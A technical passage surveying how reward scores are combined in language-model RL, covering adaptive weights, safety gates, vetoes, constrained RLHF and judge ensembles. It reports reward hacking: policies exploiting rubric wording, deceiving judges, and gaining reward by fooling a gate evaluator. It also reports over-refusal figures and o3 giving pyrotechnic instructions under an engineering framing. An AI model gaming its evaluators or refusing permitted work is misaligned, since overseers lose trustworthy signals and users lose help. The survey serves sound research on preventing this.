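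$$U_i = \text{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big) \cdot \left(1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right) \cdot \text{softplus}(-5\Delta_i)$$

and a weight of $w_i = K U_i / \sum_j U_j$. Here $\mu_i$ is the evaluator's recent average score, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages over all the evaluators, $\sigma_i$ is the spread of its scores and $\Delta_i$ is its latest change. The function $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$ keeps each factor positive. An evaluator gains weight when its scores are lower than the others', unstable, or failing to improve.

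For example, suppose accuracy averages 0.2, format and length average 0.8 each, all three have a spread of 0.4, and none is changing. The weights become about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.19 for each of the others. A wrong answer that passes the format and length checks now earns 0.39 instead of 2, while a correct answer that fails both earns 2.6 instead of 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an employer can strengthen the incentive for a task by paying more for it or by paying less for competing tasks. This method similarly raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weights on format and length.

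The table gives average results on three sets of maths problems. The researchers also tried giving accuracy twice the weight of each other score. The last column is the unweighted mean of the three scores, which they report as the overall result. The figure in the fourth row is calculated from their other numbers.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
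| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |
| Fixed, double weight on accuracy | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |

On the paper's overall score, the model trained with fixed equal weights beats the one trained with adaptive weights by 8.6 points, although it solves far fewer problems. That score uses the same equal weighting that caused the trouble in training. The adaptive model scores higher only if accuracy counts for more than 51% of the total, with the rest split evenly between format and length. Most people would probably give accuracy that much weight, since a tidy wrong answer to a maths problem is of little use. If so, equal weights never reflected what the designer wanted, and a fairer comparison for the adaptive method would be a fixed weight on accuracy well above 50%, which the researchers did not report.

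Equal weights also seem to have worked unusually badly with GRPO. With the same equal weights, accuracy was 54.34% under the older PPO algorithm and 52.54% under GDPO. GDPO changes the effective weights, but PPO used the same sum as GRPO, so the sum doesn't fully explain the collapse. Adaptive weights still raised accuracy by 3.5 points under PPO and 4.7 under GDPO. Training caused no collapse in another starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose accuracy rose from 8.49% to 15.87% with fixed weights and to 18.60% with adaptive ones.

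These are single runs, and the AIME set has only 30 different problems. The default settings for the adaptive method were also the most accurate of those tested. Accuracy with other settings was as low as 54.45%, which is far better than with fixed weights under GRPO but slightly worse than with no training.

Adaptive weights have drawbacks that these results don't show. A criterion's weight rises when its scores are low, even if the criterion is nearly impossible to meet or its judge is faulty. The same response can also earn different rewards at different training steps, so the designer no longer decides how much a gain on one evaluator offsets a loss on another. The researchers partly address this by multiplying the priorities by fixed preferences. Doubling the preference for accuracy gave 60.19%, about the same as without the doubling.

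Outside mathematics, the benefit of adaptive weights depended on how much the evaluators conflicted. For questions that require cited sources, the two scores were correctness and citation quality. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with fixed weights raised its citation score on one dataset from 38.87 to 71.71 but lowered its correctness from 21.67 to 14.83. In a similar task, one model's response described a government department fluently and cited the right document but never gave the name the question asked for. Adaptive weights raised Llama's correctness to 65.33 and its citation score to 76.98. Another test used three reward-model scores that tend to rise together, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. There, the same model averaged 81.01 with fixed weights and 81.55 with adaptive ones.

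## Gates, vetoes and products

Adaptive weights change how much each evaluator counts, but a high score on one evaluator can still make up for a low score on another. Other designs make one score conditional on another, as NVIDIA did when it gave a length bonus only to correct answers. These designs differ in how much they limit this compensation and in which behaviour they reward.

### Helpfulness times safety

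*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a new kind of safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Earlier OpenAI models had learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. This worked badly for dual-use requests, which may be innocent or harmful. For example, the older model o3 gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic composition from a distance when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a prompt asked for the same information in more suspicious words.

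The new reward scores the response instead of the request:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, such as by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative.

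When the reward is the product of a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, raising safety by 0.1 adds $0.1h$ to the reward, and raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds $0.1s$. The reward is zero if either score is zero, so a severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is, and neither does a safe response that helps nobody. The product ranks responses in the same order as the geometric mean of the two scores.

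This makes the credit for indirect help essential. Suppose a user asks for something forbidden and $h$ measures only whether the response complies. A bare refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0. A borderline answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety gets 0.18, so training would favour it over the refusal. If $h$ also gives credit for useful alternatives, a refusal that offers them might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward would then be 0.5, the highest of the three.

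Grouping the scores also affects the ranking. In the running example, let $h$ be the mean of accuracy and style. The product of $h$ and the safety score $s$ is 0.52 for the safe response C, 0.49 for the balanced response A and 0.29 for the unsafe response B. A plain average of $h$ and $s$ gives the same order, with 0.75, 0.70 and 0.63. B led under the original three-way average because safety had only a third of the weight instead of half.

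OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training by applying each to a model similar to its o4-mini, keeping the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other training data the same. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

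Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They judged the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. They also gave the safe-completion model a third fewer ratings of "unsafe", the worst of four grades.

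This is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't show how much multiplying the scores contributed. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model learned from different example responses, which included partial answers and refusals with alternatives. During reinforcement learning, it also earned credit for helpfulness, whereas refusal training rewards a model for refusing correctly. Either change could explain much of the gain on malicious requests, because the grading scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with safety advice 2. To measure the effect of the product, OpenAI would have to train a third model with the same examples and evaluators, but reward it with the average of $h$ and $s$ instead of their product.

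### Gates on essential criteria

A product reduces the reward gradually as safety falls. A gate removes it at a threshold. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train Alibaba's model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to answer questions about images. Each question has a rubric of about three criteria, some essential and some additional, and the reward is

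$$r = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k \tilde{s}_k$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $\tilde{s}_k$ its rescaled score. The format gate $m_{\text{format}}$ drops to 0 if the response falls into a repetition loop or mixes languages. The content gate $m_{\text{content}}$ drops to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two score from 0.5 up to but not including 1. The response can therefore fall slightly short on one essential criterion. Additional criteria pay only if it passes the gate.

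The rescaling makes this gate stricter than it looks, because a nearly perfect response can get no reward if another rollout is slightly better. A text-matching score can exceed 0.9 whether an answer has one mistake or ten, so Yu and colleagues spread out each criterion's scores within a group of rollouts. If all the scores are above the threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose three rollouts score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 on each of two essential criteria. The middle rollout's scores both become 0.71, which counts as two partial failures, so it gets no reward. If all three had scored 0.95, all three would have passed.

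Yu and colleagues trained the same starting model with this reward and with one that checks only the final answer. On three training datasets, the first reward gave average scores 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks. The two rewards differ in their criteria, scoring and rescaling as well as the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

A weighted sum can have the same effect as a gate if safety is pass/fail and has a large enough weight. In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to ask a clarifying question when a request could be dangerous, such as one about two cleaning products that release toxic gas when mixed. An answer gets 1.0 if it is safe, up to 0.2 for helpfulness and up to 0.075 for asking few questions, and loses 0.3 if it refuses a harmless request. The worst safe answer gets 0.7 and the best unsafe one gets 0.275, so no amount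 of helpfulness makes up for being unsafe. But the sum still gives unsafe answers more reward for being helpful, whereas a gate gives them all zero.

Such a large safety weight could make a model refuse too much. When Cai and colleagues removed the penalty for needless refusals, the model refused 33.5% of the harmless requests on a test, up from 19.7%. It was also slightly less safe despite the extra refusals.

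### Vetoes for known exploits

Developers often discover an exploit only after the policy has started using it, so *CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) adds vetoes during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring rollout with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the rollout has satisfied the wording of a criterion but not its intent, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds one that rules out the exploit. For example, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script, and the policy wrote Python code. The judge then added a criterion that the script had to be for a broadcast.

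With $K$ criteria in total, each scored 0 or 1, and $V$ as the set of added prohibitions, the reward is

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\right) \prod_{j \in V} s_j$$

The product makes breaking a prohibition cost the entire reward, not just one criterion's share of it.

Li and colleagues tested this by training the same small model with and without the product. The table also includes ordinary training on a fixed rubric.

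| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, average | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Prohibitions added to the average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Prohibitions as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |

The vetoes did better on all three benchmarks. On InfoBench, the prohibitions helped only when they acted as vetoes. The last two runs may have had different criteria, since each policy finds its own exploits, but the researchers deliberately changed only the combination rule.

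A veto can also cancel just the part of the reward that the exploit inflates. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on separately normalized scores for human preference, requested content and, for prompts that call for strict adherence, the absence of unrequested additions. The policy learned to put garbled text in its images and to make illustrations look like photographs. The researchers built detectors for both faults and used them to change only the preference score $z$:

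$$\bar{z} = z - v \cdot \max(z, 0)$$

where $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault that matters for the prompt and 0 otherwise. A faulty image with a preference score of 1.5 drops to 0, and one with −0.5 stays at −0.5. Normalized scores average zero, so the veto treats an attractive but faulty image as average, not as the worst in the batch. An image without faults keeps its score and gets no bonus, which leaves the policy little reason to please the detectors in other ways.

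The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model's images to those of the original model. The researchers repeated the experiment with two preference models, their own and the public model PickScore.

| Use of the detectors | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Passing them earns points | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Veto on every prompt | 0.559 | 0.570 |
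| Veto only where the fault matters | 0.635 | 0.571 |

The selective veto clearly beat the additive reward, and a second judge gave the same result. But the veto was no better overall than leaving the detectors out. Those two models differed by only 0.007 and 0.010, which is within sampling error for 1,000 prompts, and each figure comes from a single training run. The veto may still have changed which images were good, since the model trained with it won more of its comparisons through clean text. When Ban and colleagues averaged the parameters of the models trained with and without the veto, the averaged model scored 0.660 and 0.626, better than either model alone.

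### Credit that depends on prerequisites

Sometimes a failure should cancel only the credit that depends on it. If a response names the wrong drug, a precise dose is worthless, but a clear warning about when to call an ambulance is still useful. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, by Lv, Chen and colleagues, turns this idea into a reward. Before training, a language model reads each rubric and marks which criteria depend on which. The reward is still a weighted sum, but it replaces the judge's probability $p_i$ that the response meets criterion $i$ with

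$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where the product runs over the criterion's prerequisites $j$. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all.

Suppose naming the right drug is a strong prerequisite for credit on the dose, and the judge assigns a 90% probability that the dose is precise. If the judge also assigns a 90% probability that the drug is right, the dose counts as 0.83. If it assigns only 10% to the drug, the dose counts as 0.25. A plain sum would count the dose as 0.90 in both cases, and a hard gate would count it as 0.90 in the first and 0 in the second.

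The researchers trained two small models on medical, writing and legal tasks under three rules, with the same judge, rubrics and weights for each. A stronger judge then graded the results. The table gives averages over the three fields and three training runs. "Undeserved credit" is the average share of a rubric's points that a criterion earned even though its prerequisite failed. "Deserved credit" is the share that remained when the judge considered both the criterion and its prerequisite met.

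| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Undeserved credit | Deserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 | 9.2% | 100% |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 | 0% | 19% |
| Partial credit | 72.6 | 73.9 | 0.3% | 27% |

Hard gates did worse than no gates. They removed all the undeserved credit but also 81% of the deserved credit. One likely reason is that prerequisites form chains, so a single mistaken verdict can remove credit several steps away. On a smaller set of human-labelled cases, hard gates kept 23% of the deserved credit and the partial rule kept 65%.

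By the judge's own scores, though, the partial rule also removes nearly three quarters of the deserved credit. Its advantage may therefore come partly from shifting weight toward basic criteria, the prerequisites for others. When the researchers rewired the prerequisite links at random, the medical score fell from 62.9 to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. That doesn't show whether the shift in weight matters, because random links don't favour basic criteria. A weighted sum with extra points for those criteria would be a better test.

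Writing the conditions into the text of each criterion, while keeping the plain sum, achieved a little over half of the partial rule's improvement. The average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 under the partial rule.

When the rule applies to penalties, it can give a worse response a higher score. Suppose a basic criterion is worth 3 points and is a strong prerequisite for a fault with a 4-point penalty. A response that meets the criterion and commits the fault gets 3 − 4 = −1 point. One that fails the criterion and commits the same fault gets only a fifth of the penalty, or −0.8. A designer can avoid this by letting failed prerequisites reduce credit but not penalties, except where the penalty doesn't apply.

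### What strict rules cost

A hard gate gives every response that fails it a reward of zero, however close the response came to passing. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. If a policy passes the gate 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups of eight. When exactly one of the eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 whether its reward is 0.1 or 1. Early in training, the policy therefore learns to pass the gate but learns almost nothing about quality beyond it. OpenAI's multiplied reward avoids some of this because its safety score is graded, so a safety score of 0.3 still counts for more than 0.1.

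False alarms also do more harm under a gate. If an evaluator wrongly fails 5% of good responses on each of four essential criteria, and these errors are independent, a gate on all four rejects 19% of good responses. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that assessed 95.0% of individual criteria correctly but only 87.3% of whole responses.

Random false alarms mostly slow learning, but systematic ones teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a safety check wrongly rejects 30% of medical answers that mention a dose. An answer that includes the dose and would otherwise score 0.9 then earns 0.63 on average, so training will favour an answer that omits the dose and earns 0.7. *CARE* offers some evidence that unreliable vetoes do harm. When its judge had no reference answers, people agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions about exploits, compared with 99.1% when it had them. The model trained with those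 vetoes scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 from a fixed rubric with no vetoes.

A threshold also makes the reward jump abruptly, so a small error in the safety score can decide whether a response gets any reward. Suppose a gate requires a safety score of 0.8 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. A response whose true score is 0.85 gets nothing 31% of the time, and one whose true score is 0.75 passes just as often. The choice of threshold can also decide which response wins. If A, B and C earn their helpfulness score $h$ when they pass, A wins with a threshold of 0.65 and C wins with a threshold of 0.75. Making a response safer when it is already well above the threshold adds no reward, whereas under a product it always adds some, as long as the response is helpful.

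Finally, a model can gain the most reward by fooling the evaluator used as a gate. Under an equal average of three scores, tricking the safety evaluator into giving 1 instead of 0 adds 0.33. If that evaluator is a gate, the same trick can add 0.9. Yu and colleagues found that their judge gave undeserved credit to 18.0% of responses designed to deceive it when a program checked the answers the judge extracted, and to 21.2% without the program. If the rest of a group fails the gate, the few deceptive responses that pass receive all the positive advantage, and training makes them more common. A gate is safer when it uses the evaluator that is hardest to fool, even if another evaluator measures something more important.

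### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer may know how much harm is acceptable without knowing how many points a harmful response should lose. *Constrained training* maximizes one score while keeping the average of another within a limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a version for language models, with a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem as

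$$\max_\theta \; E[r(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[c(x, y)] \le d$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $d$ is the limit. To solve it, the training code works with

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = E\big[r(x, y) - \lambda\,(c(x, y) - d)\big]$$

and alternates between two steps. It first updates the policy to increase $L$. It then adjusts the *multiplier* $\lambda$, raising it if the average cost is above the limit and lowering it, but never below zero, if the cost is under the limit. A safety score works the same way, with a minimum in place of a maximum.

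The multiplier is a weight that training sets. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that fixing $\lambda$ turns the problem into an ordinary weighted sum. Because $\lambda$ is fixed during any one update, a response can still make up for 0.1 of extra cost with $0.1\lambda$ of extra helpfulness. A growing multiplier could also make the updates too large, so *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, divides both terms by $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 4$, helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and cost has a weight of 0.8.

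Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for cost, a cautious answer scores 0.6 and 0.1, and the limit on average cost is 0.2. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 4/3, full answers earn more, so the policy moves toward them, the average cost rises above the limit, and $\lambda$ goes up. Above 4/3, cautious answers earn more and $\lambda$ comes back down. The best solution gives a full answer a third of the time, but at 4/3 the two answers earn the same, so the combined reward doesn't favor that mixture over any other. A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an update with a proof that the final policy converges. The method also allows several limits at once, with one main objective and a minimum for each of the others.

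Developers can use the same tool against reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Moskovitz and colleagues published in 2023. In the version the 2025 paper tests, researchers first train policies without a KL penalty and find the reward-model score beyond which scores from a more trusted model stop improving. They then train a new policy to reach that score while staying close to its starting point. Exceeding the target adds no reward, so training does not encourage the policy to exploit the range where the reward model is unreliable.

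*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts constrained training to GRPO by using multipliers to combine the reward and the constraints into one signal, as older methods do. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that this normalization does not preserve the gradient of $L$. A prompt whose rewards barely differ can therefore move the policy as much as one where cost varies greatly, although the multiplier responds only to how often the policy breaks the limit.

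### Good prompts can still offset bad ones

A limit on average cost lets some responses exceed the limit. In the example above, a third of the answers have a cost of 0.4, twice the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the constraint in *Safe RLHF* as an average over both prompts and responses, so harmless answers to one kind of question can offset harmful answers to another.

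Negative costs make this worse. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe if its cost is zero or less. Nine safe responses with a cost of −1 and one dangerous response with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero, which satisfies a limit of zero. If the developer replaces negative costs with zero before averaging, the average rises to 0.9 and exceeds the limit.

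Gates, vetoes and products also let good responses to some prompts make up for failures on others, because reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over all prompts. Suppose one policy always passes a safety gate and receives a reward of 0.70 per response. Another fails the gate on 10% of prompts, where it receives 0, but receives 0.95 on the rest. The second policy's average is 0.855, so training pushes the model toward it, even though its failures might all involve the same subject, such as suicide. The gate only stops a high accuracy score from making up for a safety failure in the same response.

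Because the same parameters produce all the responses, the policy can't learn each prompt separately, and the highest average reward may not mean the best response to every prompt. An update that makes answers more detailed may improve most of them and make a few dangerous. GRPO may not correct those few, because a prompt on which every rollout fails the gate has no effect on the update.

One remedy is to set a separate limit for each type of prompt. The study of budget-aware agents does this for spending by giving each budget size its own multiplier, which rises when the agent overspends on more than a permitted share of tasks. Staying within a large budget therefore can't offset overspending on a small one. The study also shows that if a multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the agent overspends on the full permitted share of tasks.

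Other researchers have replaced the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and develops a method that guarantees this with high confidence. A later method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average, so it can account for a few very harmful responses that an average would hide. Setting a separate limit for each type of prompt is simpler, but it requires enough data for each type. In a category with only 50 test prompts, a single unsafe response changes the measured failure rate by two percentage points.

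## Several judges of the same quality

When five judges all rate the safety of one response, they are measuring the same thing, so any difference between their ratings comes from error. Combining the ratings gives an estimate of the true value, and the best rule for combining them depends on what kinds of errors the judges make.

### Four rules and the errors they guard against

In this invented example, five judges rate four responses from 0 to 1. The designer can't see the true values.

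| Error | True value | Ratings | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge too generous | 0.50 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52, 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| One judge too harsh | 0.70 | 0.20, 0.68, 0.70, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Three judges too generous | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.42, 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
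| All five too generous | 0.40 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

With five judges, the mean cuts one judge's error to a fifth of its size, and it works well when errors are small and fall in both directions. The median withstands up to two bad ratings, however bad they are, but fails once a third judge makes the same mistake. The minimum protects against generous judges as long as at least one judge isn't fooled, but a single harsh judge can give a good response a low reward.

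Subtracting a penalty for disagreement is a milder form of caution, and it lowers the reward whether the outlying judge rates too high or too low. It can also lower the reward too far, as in the first row, where the result of 0.41 is below every individual rating.

In the last row, all four rules give their highest reward to the response that fooled every judge, although the median gives the third response the same score.

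Only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt are meaningful, so each model may add its own arbitrary constant to all its scores for that prompt. The constants don't affect which response has the highest mean, but they make the median and the minimum meaningless, because the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

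### Two experiments from 2023

Researchers first tried these rules on ensembles, meaning several reward models trained for the same purpose. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the "gold" model set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of responses. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree with one another at about that rate.

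"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared three rules for combining the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. One test did not train the policy, but picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 sampled responses. The ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when responses were chosen by the mean, but not when they were chosen by the minimum or with the variance penalty.

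In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline, but they removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, removing the decline took a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less optimistic conclusion two months later. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members share a pretrained model with ensembles whose members don't.

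The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about which response was best. When two of the largest models each chose from the same 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they didn't.

The next table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. With a single reward model, it won 85.3% of the time.

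| Rule | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Pretraining the reward models separately raised the win rate by 1.5 to 2.7 points, whichever rule was used to combine their scores. The choice of rule mattered less. The plain mean came first, though on this task the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean in some comparisons with smaller reward models.

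Some faults persisted with every ensemble. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers had a list format that appeared in only 8% of the training data, in both preferred and rejected responses. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and led them to copy longer passages from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries short and removed their numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to the same changes, so combining the models did not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy produces outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

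The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because they checked for errors differently. Coste and colleagues measured success with the same gold model that had labelled the training data, so a habit that the gold model also scored highly would not have counted as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for strange habits in the outputs. They also found that a separate language-model judge, which was not trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

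The usual objection to ensembles is that they need too many computing resources. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three small scoring layers to one shared network and took the lowest of the three scores. This performed about as well as three separate reward models while using much less memory. Given the results for shared pretraining, though, three layers on one network seem unlikely to catch an error that comes from the network itself.

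### The effective number of judges

A short calculation shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra judges. Suppose $J$ judges have errors $e_1, \dots, e_J$, each with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of their mean error has $J$ terms of $\sigma^2$ from the judges themselves and $J(J-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$ from the pairs:

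$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (J-1)\rho}{J}$$

If the errors were independent, the mean of $n$ judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Ten such judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the figure above $1/\rho$, which is 1.7 here. Survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1960s for clustered samples, such as several people from one household, who give a pollster less information than the same number of strangers would.

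The formula describes the precision of an average. It can't be used to predict how often a majority vote will be right, or to detect a bias shared by the judges that raises every response's score equally. That bias is harmless in GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, but shared errors that vary between those responses are harmful.

### Why agreement proves little

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the second part and leaves the first untouched. The average disagreement among the judges, measured as the variance of their scores for one response, depends only on the second part. With equal variances and no constant differences between the judges, it is

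$$E[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

This disagreement and the variance of the mean error add up to $\sigma^2$. For five judges with a correlation of 0.6, disagreement is $0.32\sigma^2$ and the variance of the mean error is $0.68\sigma^2$. If the correlation rises to 0.9, disagreement drops to $0.08\sigma^2$ and the variance of the mean error rises to $0.92\sigma^2$, so the panel looks more reliable even though it has become less reliable.

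Afrin and Shihab also prove that a designer can never identify the judges' shared error from the scores alone. Suppose all five judges give a response 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.9, with no error, or 0.6, with every judge scoring it 0.3 too high. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is anything a designer could compute from them. The designer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer, to tell the two cases apart. A disagreement penalty can even make the problem slightly worse, because among responses with the same mean score it gives a higher reward to those on which the judges agree, including those that every judge overrates.

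#### How searching makes it worse

An error that is small on average can still be large for the response that wins. Suppose a developer samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the mean error behaves like a normal distribution with variance $v$, the chance that it exceeds $t$ for any one response is at most $e^{-t^2/2v}$. Among $K$ responses, the largest error will therefore tend to be near the point where $K e^{-t^2/2v} = 1$, which is $t = \sqrt{2v\log K}$. Afrin and Shihab make this exact. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and leaving aside any constant bias for the prompt,

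$$E[\text{score} - \text{quality}] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

for the selected response. They also show that its quality falls short of the best available response's by at most twice this amount on average.

Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 32 responses, the bound is 0.26 for a single judge and 0.22 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not lower it below 0.20, while five independent judges would lower it to 0.12. Going from 32 responses to 1,024 multiplies each of these bounds by 1.4.

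These are upper bounds. For independent normal errors, the largest error among the $K$ responses grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$ once $K$ is large, but the selected response may not be the one with the largest error, because selection also depends on quality. In simulations with 120 combinations of settings, the selected response's overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality was at most 12% of its bound.

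The theory also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided that the errors still average zero whatever the search has already found. A policy in training may well break this condition, and so lose the formula's guarantee, because it can learn what all the judges overrate and produce more of it.

#### Tests with real judges

Afrin and Shihab ran two tests with real reward models. In the first, a panel of four judges from three model families chose among 32 responses from each of two small models, and a reward model from a fourth family served as the reference. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single judge, the panel reduced the average overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, on a standardized scale. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The estimate of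 1.5 may be too low, because random noise in the reference can't be distinguished from an error that all four judges share. It may also be too high, if the reference shares some of the judges' errors.

The second test used school-level maths problems whose answers a program can check. Five judges chose from 32 attempts by a very weak model on each of 120 problems. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer to about 37% of the problems.

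| Rule | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the error correlations | 10.8% |
| CARE, a model of shared influences on the judges | 9.2% |

The gap between 10.0% and 10.8% amounts to a single problem, and no rule differed reliably from the mean. Using all five judges was about three percentage points better than using one chosen at random. The test is too small to show that the rules are equivalent, but it gives no reason to expect much improvement from a more sophisticated rule.

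### How correlated real judges are

Three other recent studies applied the effective-number formula to panels of language-model judges.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 5 models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
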